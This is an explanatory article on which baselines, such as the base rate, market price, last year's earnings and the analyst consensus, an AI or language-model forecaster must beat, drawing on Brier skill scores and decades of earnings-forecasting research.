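# Which baselines should an AI forecaster have to beat? Lessons from earnings forecasting

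## What must a forecast beat before it tells us anything?

Evaluating a forecast means comparing it with what later happened. The evaluator also needs a baseline, which is a simple or freely available forecast to compare with the more elaborate one. For example, today's temperature can serve as a baseline for tomorrow's, and last year's profit for this year's. Baselines are needed for forecasts of weather, economic growth, inflation and company profits, and now for forecasts made by language models.

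A forecast needs a baseline to beat because some things are easy to predict. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is a forecast of high quality but little value. Meteorologists therefore distinguish accuracy, which is how close forecasts come to the outcomes, from skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually "no change" or the long-run average.

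People now ask language models to forecast elections, wars and share prices, and researchers publish scores for those forecasts. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell from the scores whether a model's forecasts are any better than those they could easily have taken from last year's accounts or a betting market.

### Why a score means little alone

In 1884, Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts, 100 of which called for a tornado. He put their accuracy at 95.6 to 98.6 percent. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, he would have scored 98.2 percent by forecasting "no tornadoes" every time. Finley's forecasts could still have been useful, since a constant "no" never warns anyone. But correct calls on quiet days make up most of the accuracy figure, so it cannot show whether the 100 tornado warnings were any good.

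The same thing happens with AI. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five language models on 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The models answered between 64.3% and 69.3% correctly, but 60% of the questions resolved "no". Answering "no" every time would therefore have produced only about 13 fewer correct answers than the weakest model gave.

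The percentage of correct calls also ignores the forecaster's confidence, because forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as "yes". For both reasons, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) accepts it as a sanity check but not as a main measure for yes/no questions. An average error in dollars or degrees is similarly hard to judge without knowing how much the outcome usually varies. Missing a company's profit by five cents a share is very good if profits swing by a dollar from year to year, but bad if they move by three cents.

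### The Brier score and the skill score

For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A coin-flipper who answers 50% to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens, since every gap is 0.5.

Suppose that of 100 questions 8 resolve yes. A forecaster who has read none of them, and who says 8% each time, is off by 0.92 on eight questions and by 0.08 on ninety-two. The squares are 0.8464 and 0.0064. Eight of the first and ninety-two of the second add up to 7.36, so the Brier score is 0.0736. Now a language model answers the same questions and scores 0.10. Next to the coin-flipper's 0.25 this looks excellent. The skill score gives a different picture. It is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's error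 to the baseline's:

Skill score = 1 − 0.10 / 0.0736 ≈ −0.36

A score of zero would mean the model did no better than the baseline. Its score of −0.36 means its error is 36% larger than if it had always forecast the base rate, which is how often such questions resolve yes.

Why the unread 8% does so well follows from a short calculation that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out. Let the true chance of an event be q and the stated probability p. With chance q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise the penalty is p². The expected score is therefore

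q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for misstating the chance. It is zero only when p equals q, which is why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. The second term remains however honest the forecaster is. It is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and 0.0736 for an event with an 8% chance, so even unskilled forecasters tend to get good Brier scores on rare events.

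Brier scores from two different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and even within one set the average can mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 coin-toss questions mixed with 50 questions about events that have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but cuts the error on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second scores better, but the first would be more useful to somebody worried about earthquakes.

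Some leaderboards now report the Brier Index. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) introduced it for ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of language models with human forecasters. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. It is not a percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

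| Forecaster, on the 100 questions | Brier score | Brier Index | Skill score against "always 8%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.2500 | 50.0 | −2.40 |
| Language model | 0.1000 | 68.4 | −0.36 |
| Always 8% | 0.0736 | 72.9 | 0 |

Epoch AI, a research group that charts ForecastBench results, describes a score of 50 as an uninformed guess. On these 100 questions, guessing the base rate every time earns 72.9, even though it uses no information about any individual question. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty, so this result does not carry over to it directly, but a reader who sees an unadjusted score of 68 should ask what the base rate would have earned.

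Cases like the invented one do occur. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) sampled 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave six language models the bare question, with no web search. On the roughly 1,500 questions that settled after the end of June 2025, a constant forecast at the base rate scored 0.216. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.234, which is better than a coin-flipper's 0.25 but worse than the constant. Four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which gives skill scores of roughly 0.11 to 0.15. The constant achieved roughly 50–60% of their improvement over the coin-flipper. These are old models working without search, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do today.

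Li and colleagues computed the base rate from the outcomes themselves, as in the 8% example above, and nobody had that number on the day of the forecast. A forecaster would have had to estimate it from earlier questions and would usually have done somewhat worse. The base rate is therefore slightly harder to beat than its simplicity suggests.

A skill score also depends on the baseline in its denominator. Nel divides by the score of the base rate. *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of ten models with web search, divides by the score of the market price at the time of the forecast. Both call the result a Brier skill score, but the same forecasts could easily score positive on the first and negative on the second.

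### Three baselines for company earnings

Earnings per share (EPS) is a company's profit for a period divided by the number of its shares. It is well suited to studying baselines because thousands of companies publish it on a fixed schedule, and because it has three easy-to-obtain forecasts, each based on different information.

The random walk forecast is that next year's EPS will equal this year's:

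Forecast = EPS of the latest year

For quarterly figures, researchers generally use the seasonal random walk, which takes the figure from the same quarter of the previous year, because a toy shop's spring earnings are a poor guide to its Christmas earnings. Like the ordinary random walk, it uses only one past number. Cao and You (2021), in *Fundamental Analysis via Machine Learning*, call the random walk a natural benchmark for other earnings models, on the grounds that it is simple and more sophisticated models have had trouble beating it.

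A ratio-based model draws on the rest of the published accounts. It is a statistical model that predicts earnings from accounting figures and the ratios between them, with weights estimated across many firms:

Forecast = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

The X's are items from the accounts and the a's are the weights. In the residual income model, one version that Cao and You test, the inputs are this year's earnings, a marker for companies that made a loss, the product of those two (so that losses can fade faster than profits), the book value of the shareholders' stake, and accruals, roughly the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash. To forecast from a given year, Cao and You estimate the weights on all companies' data from the ten years before it and apply them to that year's accounts. Some models of this family also use the share price. That may improve the forecast, but the price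 reflects investors' expectations, so the model no longer shows how useful the accounts alone are for forecasting.

The consensus is the average or median of the forecasts that financial analysts currently have on record:

Forecast = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

The analyst consensus draws on whatever the analysts know, including last year's figure, the company's accounts, managers' hints, competitors' reports, and other analysts' views. It is easy to look up, but producing it requires paying many analysts. For questions about world events, where there are often no accounts or analysts, the equivalent baseline is a crowd's median forecast or a market price.

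More information does not guarantee a smaller error. Suppose a firm earned 2.00 dollars a share last year. A ratio-based model predicts 2.06 for this year, the consensus is 2.20, and a language model predicts 2.16. The firm then reports 2.12. Researchers often divide such errors by the share price to make large and small companies comparable, and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. The table assumes a share price of 40 dollars.

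| Forecast | EPS | Error (dollars) | Error (basis points of price) | Language model's skill score against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2.00 | 0.12 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Ratio-based model | 2.06 | 0.06 | 15 | 0.33 |
| Consensus | 2.20 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Language model | 2.16 | 0.04 | 10 | – |

The language model wins against all three, and the consensus, with the most information behind it, loses to the ratio-based model.

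We cannot tell from a single outcome whether a forecast reflected good judgement or luck, and with four forecasts, one is bound to look good. The language model comes closest only if actual earnings are between 2.11 and 2.18. If the firm had earned two cents less, the ratio-based model would have been closest, and if it had earned 2.20, the consensus would have been exactly right.

Real earnings are also much more erratic than this firm's. Cao and You find that, over 134,154 yearly observations of US companies between 1975 and 2019, the random walk misses by an average of 7.6% of market value, while the median miss is 3.1%. A minority of very large misses raises the average, so a model that happens to do well on those companies will look very good in a small sample. Adding firms from the same year only partly helps, because a recession hits most of them together.

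Event forecasts are no easier to rank. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an evaluator needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over the market price. Detecting half that advantage takes about four times as many questions.

### More accurate, more informative, or cheaper

With enough firms, an evaluator can make three different claims about a model: that its forecasts are more accurate than a baseline, that they add information to the baseline, or that the model can replace the baseline at lower cost. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one of them can be true while another is false.

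Accuracy is the simplest thing to test. The evaluator compares the average errors of the model and the baseline on the same firms, using forecasts made on the same day. The result applies only to that baseline. A model that beats the random walk either used information besides last year's figure or was lucky, and any extra information may have come from the published accounts, which anyone can read.

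Better accuracy also does not establish that the model contributed anything new. In the invented example, the forecast of 2.16 is a weighted average of four parts consensus and one part last year's figure ((4 × 2.20 + 2.00) / 5). A language model could have produced it by finding those two numbers and averaging them with these weights. The forecast would then have been more accurate than either number without adding any information to them.

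To add information, a forecast must improve the prediction of somebody who already has the baseline, but it need not be more accurate than the baseline. In the example, the consensus was less accurate than the ratio-based model, yet their average, 2.13, was one cent from the truth and closer than anything in the table. One was too high and the other too low, so their errors largely cancelled. Over many forecasts, averaging helps whenever two forecasters make sufficiently different mistakes and neither is far less accurate than the other. The standard test is to regress the outcomes on both forecasts at once and see whether each gets a nonzero weight. *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts* (Fair and Shiller, 1988) applied this test to forecasts of US output.

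*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of this among AI forecasters. It describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several language-model agents search the news and a supervising agent reconciles their forecasts. On 1,610 forecasts drawn from heavily traded prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.1258 against 0.1106. But combining its forecasts with the market price did better than the price alone, so they would still have helped a trader who already had the price.

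Alur and colleagues point out that the best overall language-model forecaster in the original ForecastBench study was given the market price in its instructions and scored 0.109 on the market questions, where lower is better. The price alone scored 0.096, so the model would have done better by copying it. Compared only with a coin flip, 0.109 would have looked like real forecasting ability.

A model can replace a baseline without beating it if it comes close enough in accuracy for the purpose at hand and is cheaper, quicker or available where the baseline is not. For example, many small companies have few or no analysts covering them, so a model that roughly matched the usual accuracy of a consensus would be worth having. The acceptable gap in accuracy depends on the decision, and evaluators should set it before looking at the results.

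A model can't be cheaper than the random walk, which just reuses last year's figure, so it has to be more accurate or add information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies the same standard to the parts of a system: the language component should improve the forecast enough to justify its expense. The survey cites one experiment in which removing that component from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or raised it. Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in cost. In Nel's test, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting cost $30.32 for the 300 questions and was right 65.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.2 cost $0.36 and was right 64.3% of the time. Such figures are scarce. Xu and colleagues report a small audit of benchmark papers in which none of the eight on AI agents disclosed the cost of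 running the models.

To show that a model can replace a baseline, an evaluator also has to run it with the baseline withheld, a step that is easy to miss. A model that reads the analysts' consensus or looks up the market price before answering may well add information to that baseline, but it cannot replace a forecast it depends on. Alur and colleagues ran this test on ForecastBench's market questions, blocking the best-known prediction markets from the search results. Their system's Brier score went from 0.075 with the price to 0.085 without it. The price alone scored 0.096, so the system was more accurate than the price on those questions even without seeing it.

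## When do analysts beat last year's earnings figure?

Analysts know last year's earnings figure before they start forecasting, so they should seldom do worse than it. Their forecasts for the current year are usually more accurate, but only modestly so until the year is well under way. For earnings two or three years ahead, last year's figure is often more accurate than the analysts' forecasts.

### How annual earnings came to look like a random walk

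In *Higgledy Piggledy Growth* (1962), the Oxford economist Ian Little found hardly any sign that British companies whose profits had grown quickly went on growing quickly. One would expect them to, since such a company may hold a patent, own a famous brand or have unusually good managers. Rayner and Little (1966) continued the work in *Higgledy piggledy growth again*, using British earnings and dividends from 1951 to 1961.

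Brealey's *An Introduction to Risk and Return from Common Stocks* (1969) described similar tests on American companies. One test compared the percentage change in each company's earnings in one year with the change in the next, for about 700 industrial companies. If fast growers kept growing fast, the two changes would be positively correlated. Between 1951 and 1964 the average correlation was −0.06. Comparing companies only with others in their own industry gave −0.03, and following 217 companies individually from 1948 to 1966 gave −0.13.

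In a random walk, each year's earnings are last year's plus an unpredictable change:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Successive changes then have a correlation of zero, and the best forecast that anyone can make from past earnings is the latest figure. Suppose instead that earnings scatter around a fixed normal level m:

Eₜ = m + vₜ

If a company's earnings in year t, vₜ, varied independently around a fixed long-run average, the best forecast would be that average. This year's change would be vₜ − vₜ₋₁ and next year's would be vₜ₊₁ − vₜ. A high vₜ would raise the first and lower the second, so the correlation between successive changes would be −0.5. The correlations Brealey reports are much nearer to zero but slightly negative, so unusually good and bad years did tend to reverse a little. His main explanation was one-off events, such as a factory fire that depresses earnings in one year and is followed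 by a recovery that raises them.

Simple correlations could miss a pattern that an experienced analyst would notice. In another of the tests, 60 investment analysts each looked at the past earnings of four unnamed companies and ranked them by how well they expected earnings to do the following year. Of the 60 rankings, 28 correlated positively with what happened, and the average correlation was −0.01, so the analysts did no better than chance. Brealey did not blame them, since in practice analysts use much more than a list of past earnings.

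Later studies mostly agreed, according to the literature review in *A re-examination of analysts’ superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2010). *Some time series properties of accounting income* (Ball and Watts, 1972) again found that annual earnings were close to a random walk. Two 1977 studies, one by Albrecht, Lookabill and McKeown and the other by Watts and Leftwich (*Time-Series of Annual Accounting Earnings*), compared the random walk with more complicated models and found that it did at least as well. In a 1993 survey of the field, Lawrence Brown called the question "pretty much resolved by the late 1970s".

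Those studies tested only whether a company's own past earnings help to predict its next change in earnings, so other information may still help. *It's Not Higgledy-Piggledy Growth!* (1992) found that companies whose shares were expensive relative to their earnings went on to have significantly faster earnings growth than companies whose shares were cheap, so investors had some idea of which companies would grow faster. The evidence is weaker over longer periods. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, found no more persistence in long-term earnings growth than chance would produce, and valuation ratios had only limited power to predict it.

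### Why richer models rarely won

Alternatives to the random walk included the random walk with drift, which adds the company's average past growth to its latest earnings, and Box-Jenkins models, which forecast a series from its own earlier values and earlier forecast errors. Both can fit a company's history more closely than a plain random walk can, but forecasters must estimate their parameters from that history, and the estimates contain errors.

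The cost is easy to work out for the random walk with drift. Suppose a company's earnings grow by d a year on average, and that the yearly changes vary around d with a standard deviation of σ. A forecaster who ignores the growth has an expected squared error of σ² + d². A forecaster who estimates the growth from n past changes gets rid of d², but the estimate is itself off by an amount whose expected square is σ²/n, so the total is σ² + σ²/n. Estimating the growth reduces the error only if

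d > σ / √n

Suppose a company earns $2.00 a share, and its earnings grow by 8 cents a year with random swings of about 30 cents. With ten past changes, the typical error in estimating the growth is 9.5 cents. That is larger than the growth itself, so the forecaster does better to ignore the growth, even though it is real. With 20 past changes, the error falls to 6.7 cents, and estimating the growth starts to improve the forecast, provided the growth rate has stayed the same for all 20 years. A Box-Jenkins model usually has more parameters to estimate, and each adds a similar error.

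A second problem is that the models in the early studies needed between 10 and 20 years of earnings, which young companies don't have. Bradshaw and colleagues calculate that a ten-year requirement would have removed more than 60% of the observations in their sample. The remaining companies would have been survivors, which tend to be larger and steadier than the rest.

Whether the plain random walk beats the version with drift also depends on how researchers measure earnings. Albrecht and colleagues found that the plain version was more accurate when they divided earnings by shareholders' equity and less accurate when they did not. This is probably because companies retain part of their profits, so their equity and total earnings grow together, while the ratio between the two has no particular reason to rise.

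### Quarterly earnings

For quarterly earnings, by contrast, elaborate models have consistently beaten the simple random walk. One reason is that quarterly earnings are seasonal, which the seasonal random walk accounts for by using the figure from the same quarter a year earlier as its forecast.

Even the seasonal random walk leaves something on the table. Ball and Bartov, in *How naive is the stock market's use of earnings information*, discuss the hypothesis that investors rely on it and overlook a regularity in its errors: when a company beats its year-earlier figure by an unusual amount in one quarter, it tends to do so again in the next. Suppose a toy shop opened new branches in January and its spring earnings rose from 0.50 to 0.60 dollars a share. Last summer it earned 0.40, so the seasonal random walk for this summer is 0.40. But the new branches will still be open in the summer.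 A slightly better model carries part of the latest increase forward:

Forecast = same quarter last year + φ × (latest quarter − its counterpart a year earlier)

If 40% of such an increase has typically persisted, φ is 0.4 and the forecast is 0.44. Quarterly data also make φ easier to estimate, because each company reports four figures a year. A forecaster could beat the seasonal random walk on quarterly earnings just by noticing that these changes partly persist, so a careful evaluator would include the adjusted version as another baseline.

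Annual totals smooth away the seasons, and most of the literature on long-range forecasts uses them.

### The first contests with analysts

Researchers needed analysts' forecasts before they could compare them with these models. Cragg and Malkiel (1968) collected growth forecasts for 185 corporations from five investment firms. Brown and Rozeff (1978) compared analysts with three statistical models on 50 firms, using forecasts from one to five quarters ahead for 1972 to 1975, and found that the analysts were significantly more accurate.

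Fried and Givoly (1982) used probably the most extensive sample of that period, with 424 firms from 1969 to 1979. The analysts missed reported earnings by an average of 16.4%, and the random walk missed by 20.3%. Adding each firm's past growth to the random walk reduced its error to 19.3%, so allowing for growth did help a little in this sample, where every firm had at least ten years of records. The table adds four other comparisons from the review by Bradshaw and colleagues: Collins and Hopwood (1980), Hopwood and McKeown (1982), Brown, Hagerman, Griffin and Zmijewski (1987), and O'Brien (1988). The skill scores are calculated from the errors.

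| Study | Firms | Forecast made | Analysts' error | Error of the statistical forecast | Analysts' skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and Hopwood | 50 | four quarters ahead | 31.7% | 32.9% (best of four models) | 0.04 |
| Fried and Givoly | 424 | eight months before year-end | 16.4% | 20.3% (random walk) | 0.19 |
| Hopwood and McKeown | 258 | four quarters ahead | 22.5% | 26.1% (random walk) | 0.14 |
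| Brown, Hagerman and colleagues | 233 | three quarters ahead | 28.7% | 33.0% (time-series models) | 0.13 |
| O'Brien | 184 | 240 trading days ahead | $0.74 | $0.96 (time-series model) | 0.23 |

The studies treated extreme errors differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the analysts beat the baseline in every row, and their errors were between 4% and 23% smaller. That advantage is real but rather small for people who could read the accounts, follow the industry and talk to managers.

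Brown, Hagerman and colleagues also found two sources of the analysts' advantage. Analysts made better use of the information available on the day the statistical forecast became possible, and they used information that arrived after that day, which the study calls a timing advantage. Suppose a firm has just reported earnings of 2.00 dollars a share, which is now the random walk forecast for next year. An analyst forecasts 2.08 on the same day and raises the forecast to 2.15 three months later, after a good quarter. The firm eventually earns 2.20. The random walk was off by 20 cents and the analyst's final forecast by 5, so the analyst was 15 cents closer. Eight of those cents come from making better use of the same information. The other seven come from information that arrived later, and anyone who read the quarterly report would have gained some of them.

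Fried and Givoly's comparison gave analysts little timing advantage. Companies usually publish their annual results within four months of the year-end, and the analysts' forecasts were made at about that time, eight months before the next year-end. Most of the 19% in the table therefore probably comes from analysts making better use of the same information.

After 1987, research on statistical forecasts of earnings declined sharply. In a 2001 review, S. P. Kothari described it as close to extinction, because analysts' forecasts were a better substitute and cheap to obtain. Accounting researchers went on to use analysts' forecasts as a proxy for investors' expectations, for small companies as well as large ones and for earnings up to five years ahead. But the early comparisons had sampled mainly large, mature firms and had tested no forecasts more than about two years ahead.

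### Thirty-six months of forecasts

Bradshaw and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale. They compared monthly consensus forecasts from I/B/E/S, a commercial database of analysts' forecasts, with the earnings that companies reported between 1983 and 2008. The one-year comparison alone covers 844,643 consensus forecasts for 10,919 companies, and the median company had five analysts. They left out companies that made a loss in the base year, because losses persist less than profits do, but adding them back did not change the overall conclusions.

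For each forecast they calculated

Analysts' lead = (|random walk − actual| − |consensus − actual|) / share price

and averaged the results. A positive number means that the analysts were closer. Dividing by the share price, rather than by earnings as the early studies did, keeps companies with almost no earnings from dominating the average.

Month 0 is the month in which a company announces its earnings for the year, and month 35 is almost three years earlier. The random walk forecast is the latest annual EPS, which comes from one year before the target year for months 0 to 11, two years before for months 12 to 23, and three years before for months 24 to 35. In a further test, Bradshaw and colleagues updated the random walk every quarter, using the sum of the latest four quarters. The table gives the analysts' lead in basis points of the share price.

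| Months before the announcement | Lead over the latest annual figure | Lead over the latest four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 282 | 62 |
| 4 | 201 | 73 |
| 11 | 35 | 46 |
| 12 | 134 | 60 |
| 23 | −14 | −3 |
| 24 | 66 | 12 |
| 35 | −41 | −26 |

In the month of the announcement, analysts' forecasts are more accurate than the old annual earnings figure by 282 basis points of the share price, or $1.13 on a $40 share. Eleven months earlier, their advantage is about an eighth as large, at 35 basis points, or 14 cents. Twenty-two months before the announcement, the old figure is more accurate, and at 23 months its advantage is 14 basis points, or less than 6 cents.

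However, the lead over the annual figure does not shrink steadily. It is 35 basis points at month 11 and 134 at month 12. At month 12, the company is about to publish its results for the previous year. Analysts have seen three of that year's four quarters, while the random walk still uses the results from the year before. A month later, the random walk switches to the newly published results, which cuts the analysts' lead by about 100 basis points even though their forecasts have not got worse. The same thing happens between months 24 and 23, when a lead of 66 basis points turns into a deficit of 14.

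Updating the baseline every quarter removes most of this effect. In the announcement month, the latest four quarters are the last quarter of the previous year and the first three of the current one. The updated forecast therefore combines three known results with a seasonal random walk for the missing quarter. Against this baseline, the analysts' lead in month 0 falls from 282 basis points to 62, and it never exceeds 73 in the three years. More than 75% of their apparent lead in the announcement month came from figures the companies had already published.

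Small differences between the columns mean little. At month 11 the latest four quarters are the previous year, so the two versions of the random walk are identical, but the leads are 35 and 46 because fewer companies have the quarterly data. A change from 282 to 62 is much too large to result from this difference in companies.

Bradshaw and colleagues also asked which forecast was closer to what investors expected. If investors expect $2.20 and the company reports $2.00, its share price should fall, so the errors of a forecast that matches investors' expectations should correlate with share returns. They regressed returns between the forecast and the announcement on each forecast's errors separately. The coefficient for the annual random walk was 47% as large as the coefficient for the analysts in month 0, 72% at month 11, 103% at month 23 and 110% at month 35. Investors also seem to have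 relied on something like the old figure at long range. With the quarterly update, the ratio in month 0 rose to 95%, which is statistically indistinguishable from equality.

### Which companies and which forecasts

Analysts did much better against the random walk on established companies than on new ones. Eleven months before the announcement, the analysts' average error was 305 basis points for companies that had been in the database for at least five years, against 347 for the random walk, a skill score of 0.12. For companies in their first year in the database, the errors were 409 and 426, a skill score of 0.04. Twenty-three months before the announcement, the analysts' average error was 3 basis points smaller than the random walk's for the established companies and 56 basis points larger for the new ones.

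Size and coverage matter in a similar way. For small companies, those with sales below the median, analysts beat last year's figure by 22 basis points at month 11 but trailed it by 47 at month 23. For companies with only one or two analysts, they led by 12 and trailed by 42. A consensus of two forecasts gains little from averaging, and small companies are often harder to forecast. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to replace the consensus where it is poor or missing, because last year's figure is only slightly less accurate for such companies a year ahead and is more accurate further out. The study could not test companies with no analysts, which made up about a quarter of listed US companies in the later years of the sample. Most of them were very small.

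The most striking split is between predicted rises and predicted falls. At month 11 there were 59,086 cases in which analysts predicted that earnings would rise, and their average lead over the random walk in those cases was less than one basis point. In the 11,789 cases in which they predicted a fall, their lead was 209 basis points. Predicted falls were 16.6% of the total, or one case in six, so their contribution to the overall lead was

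0.166 × 209 ≈ 35 basis points

which is the whole of it. When analysts said, almost a year ahead, that earnings would go up, readers would on average have done just as well with last year's figure.

Closer to the announcement, predicted rises become informative as well. At month 23, analysts predicted a fall in fewer than one case in twelve. They beat last year's figure by 168 basis points in those cases and trailed it by 29 in the other cases. In month 0, they led by 115 basis points when they predicted a rise and by 553 when they predicted a fall. Predicted falls made up 38% of cases that month and accounted for about three quarters of the overall lead of 282 basis points.

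A plausible reason for this pattern is that analysts usually predict rises for most companies, so a predicted fall probably reflects definite bad news. Falls can also be much larger than rises, and last year's figure is then badly wrong. A user could take the consensus when it predicts a fall and the latest annual figure otherwise. At month 23, this rule would have had an average error 27 basis points lower than the consensus and 13 lower than the random walk. But the rule was devised after looking at the results, so it would need testing on later years before anyone relied on it.

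The figures above also call for caution because they come from the 2010 draft, which seems to conflict with the published version. *A Re-Examination of Analysts' Superiority Over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2012) lists predicted falls in its abstract among the cases in which the random walk is more accurate. In the draft, analysts are more accurate on predicted falls at all 36 horizons. These two results are unlikely to both be right about the same data, though the draft's numbers are at least consistent with its overall averages.

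Analysts also do better against the random walk when they predict large changes than small ones shortly before the announcement, but worse when they forecast far ahead. One month before the announcement, they beat the random walk by 570 basis points on the third of forecasts that predicted the largest changes and by 44 on the third that predicted the smallest. Twenty-three months before, they trailed it by 61 basis points on the largest predicted changes and beat it by 27 on the smallest. A forecast of a big change shortly before the announcement usually means that the analyst has seen the quarterly results, whereas one made two years earlier is mostly a guess.

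### Two years ahead and beyond

Few analysts publish a figure for earnings three years ahead. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore constructed most of their three-year forecasts from the analysts' two-year forecast and their estimate of long-term growth:

Three-year forecast = two-year forecast × (1 + long-term growth rate)

If the two-year forecast is 2.40 dollars and analysts expect long-term growth of 15%, the formula gives a three-year forecast of 2.76 dollars, a figure no analyst wrote down. Forecasts of this kind trailed the random walk from month 31 onwards, by 12 basis points at first and 41 at month 35. Where analysts published an explicit three-year forecast, they also fell behind the random walk, but by less. They led by 54 basis points at month 24, were level around months 28 to 30, and trailed by 8 to 20 basis points from month 31 to month 35. (The draft's text omits the minus sign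 from the last of these figures.) The formula therefore accounts for part of the analysts' shortfall at three years, though the two groups of companies also differ, and explicit forecasts exist for only about a quarter as many cases at month 35.

Lacina, Lee and Xu (2012) found in *An Evaluation of Financial Analysts and Naïve Methods in Forecasting Long-Term Earnings* that analysts' forecasts for the fourth and fifth years were no more accurate than a random walk, with or without an allowance for growth in the economy. The naive forecasts also contained much information that the analysts' long-term forecasts lacked, so someone who had the analysts' figures would still have gained from looking at past earnings. Chan and colleagues similarly found that the growth forecasts in I/B/E/S were too optimistic and added little to the prediction of actual growth.

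The published version of the Bradshaw study adds a third forecast for the longer horizons, which Bradshaw and colleagues call a naive extrapolation of the analysts' one-year forecast. It mechanically extends the analysts' figure for the first year to the second and third years. The simplest rule of this type would repeat the one-year forecast for each later year. The extrapolation predicted earnings both two and three years ahead more accurately than the random walk or the analysts' own forecasts for those years.

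The result fits the rest of the evidence quite well. Analysts know things about the current year that last year's accounts do not contain, and the extrapolation keeps that knowledge. It drops their view of how earnings will develop afterwards, which was apparently making their forecasts worse. For forecasts two or three years ahead, the analysts' one-year figure is therefore a stronger baseline than the latest annual figure or the published consensus, and it is just as easy to look up. A new model that beats both of those may still lose to it.

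### Optimism and old forecasts in the consensus

The analysts' trouble at long range has a lot to do with optimism. In the 2010 draft, the median random walk forecast was too low by 52 basis points at month 11, 82 at month 23 and 108 at month 35, because earnings tend to grow and the random walk ignores growth. The median consensus forecast was too high by 30, 104 and 173 basis points at the same horizons. The analysts' median error was therefore smaller than the random walk's at 11 months but larger at 23 and 35 months, when the random walk was also more accurate on average.

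Analysts have reasons to be optimistic that have nothing to do with forecasting. Their employers may want to underwrite a company's next share issue, or to earn commissions from clients who buy its shares. Analysts may also want to stay on good terms with the managers who answer their questions. But visibly wrong forecasts hurt their reputation. An inflated forecast for three years from now carries little of this risk, because hardly anyone will check it, while a forecast for next month can be checked almost at once.

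The bias seems to change direction near the announcement. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) describe a "walk-down", in which analysts start high and lower their forecasts to a level that the company can beat. The American Accounting Association's *In revising their forecasts of companies’ current earnings, analysts accentuate the negative* summarizes related research showing that analysts tend to stress the negative when they revise their forecasts for the current quarter. So no single correction for bias would work at every horizon. At long horizons, though, the optimism is regular enough that a competing forecaster could improve on the accuracy of the consensus by quoting a somewhat lower number, without knowing anything about the individual company.

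Rules can also change the bias. Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in the United States in October 2000, stopped companies from giving important information to selected analysts before the public. Bradshaw and colleagues found that analysts' lead over the random walk was larger after the change at 32 of the 36 monthly horizons, even though analysts had lost this access. The comparison allowed for company size, the number of analysts and other differences. Earlier research had found that analysts put more work into gathering information after the rule and made less biased forecasts. The data end in 2008, so they don't cover analysts who now work with language models.

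The consensus has another weakness, which is age. It averages the forecasts on record, and analysts update theirs on different days. Suppose ten analysts forecast 2.20 dollars for a company, and the company then issues a profit warning. Six of them cut their forecasts to 1.80 within the week and the other four are slow. The consensus is now

(6 × 1.80 + 4 × 2.20) / 10 = 1.96

If the company earns 1.80, the consensus misses by 16 cents although most analysts were exactly right. O'Brien tested whether such delays matter and found that the single most recent forecast was at least as accurate as the mean or median of all forecasts. Averaging normally cancels individual mistakes, but here that benefit was apparently no greater than the harm from including old forecasts.

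A forecaster with access to current news can easily beat an old consensus. A language model that reads the profit warning and answers 1.80 beats the consensus by 16 cents, but so would a reader who copied the latest analyst's forecast. Last year's accounts would be even easier to beat that week. A baseline should therefore be as up to date as the forecaster it is compared with, which an evaluator can arrange fairly easily for earnings. If the model answers in October, the random walk should use the latest four quarters published by that day, and the consensus should include only forecasts that analysts issued or confirmed after the most recent company news.

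## Do accounting ratios improve on last year's earnings?

The random walk uses only one of the dozens of figures in a company's accounts. The others give clues about whether this year's profit will last, but for decades models that used them were at best slightly more accurate than the random walk, and one widely used model was less accurate. The clearest improvement came with machine-learning models, which learn from past data how to combine many inputs. The best have average errors about 10% smaller than the random walk's.

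### Why the rest of the accounts should help

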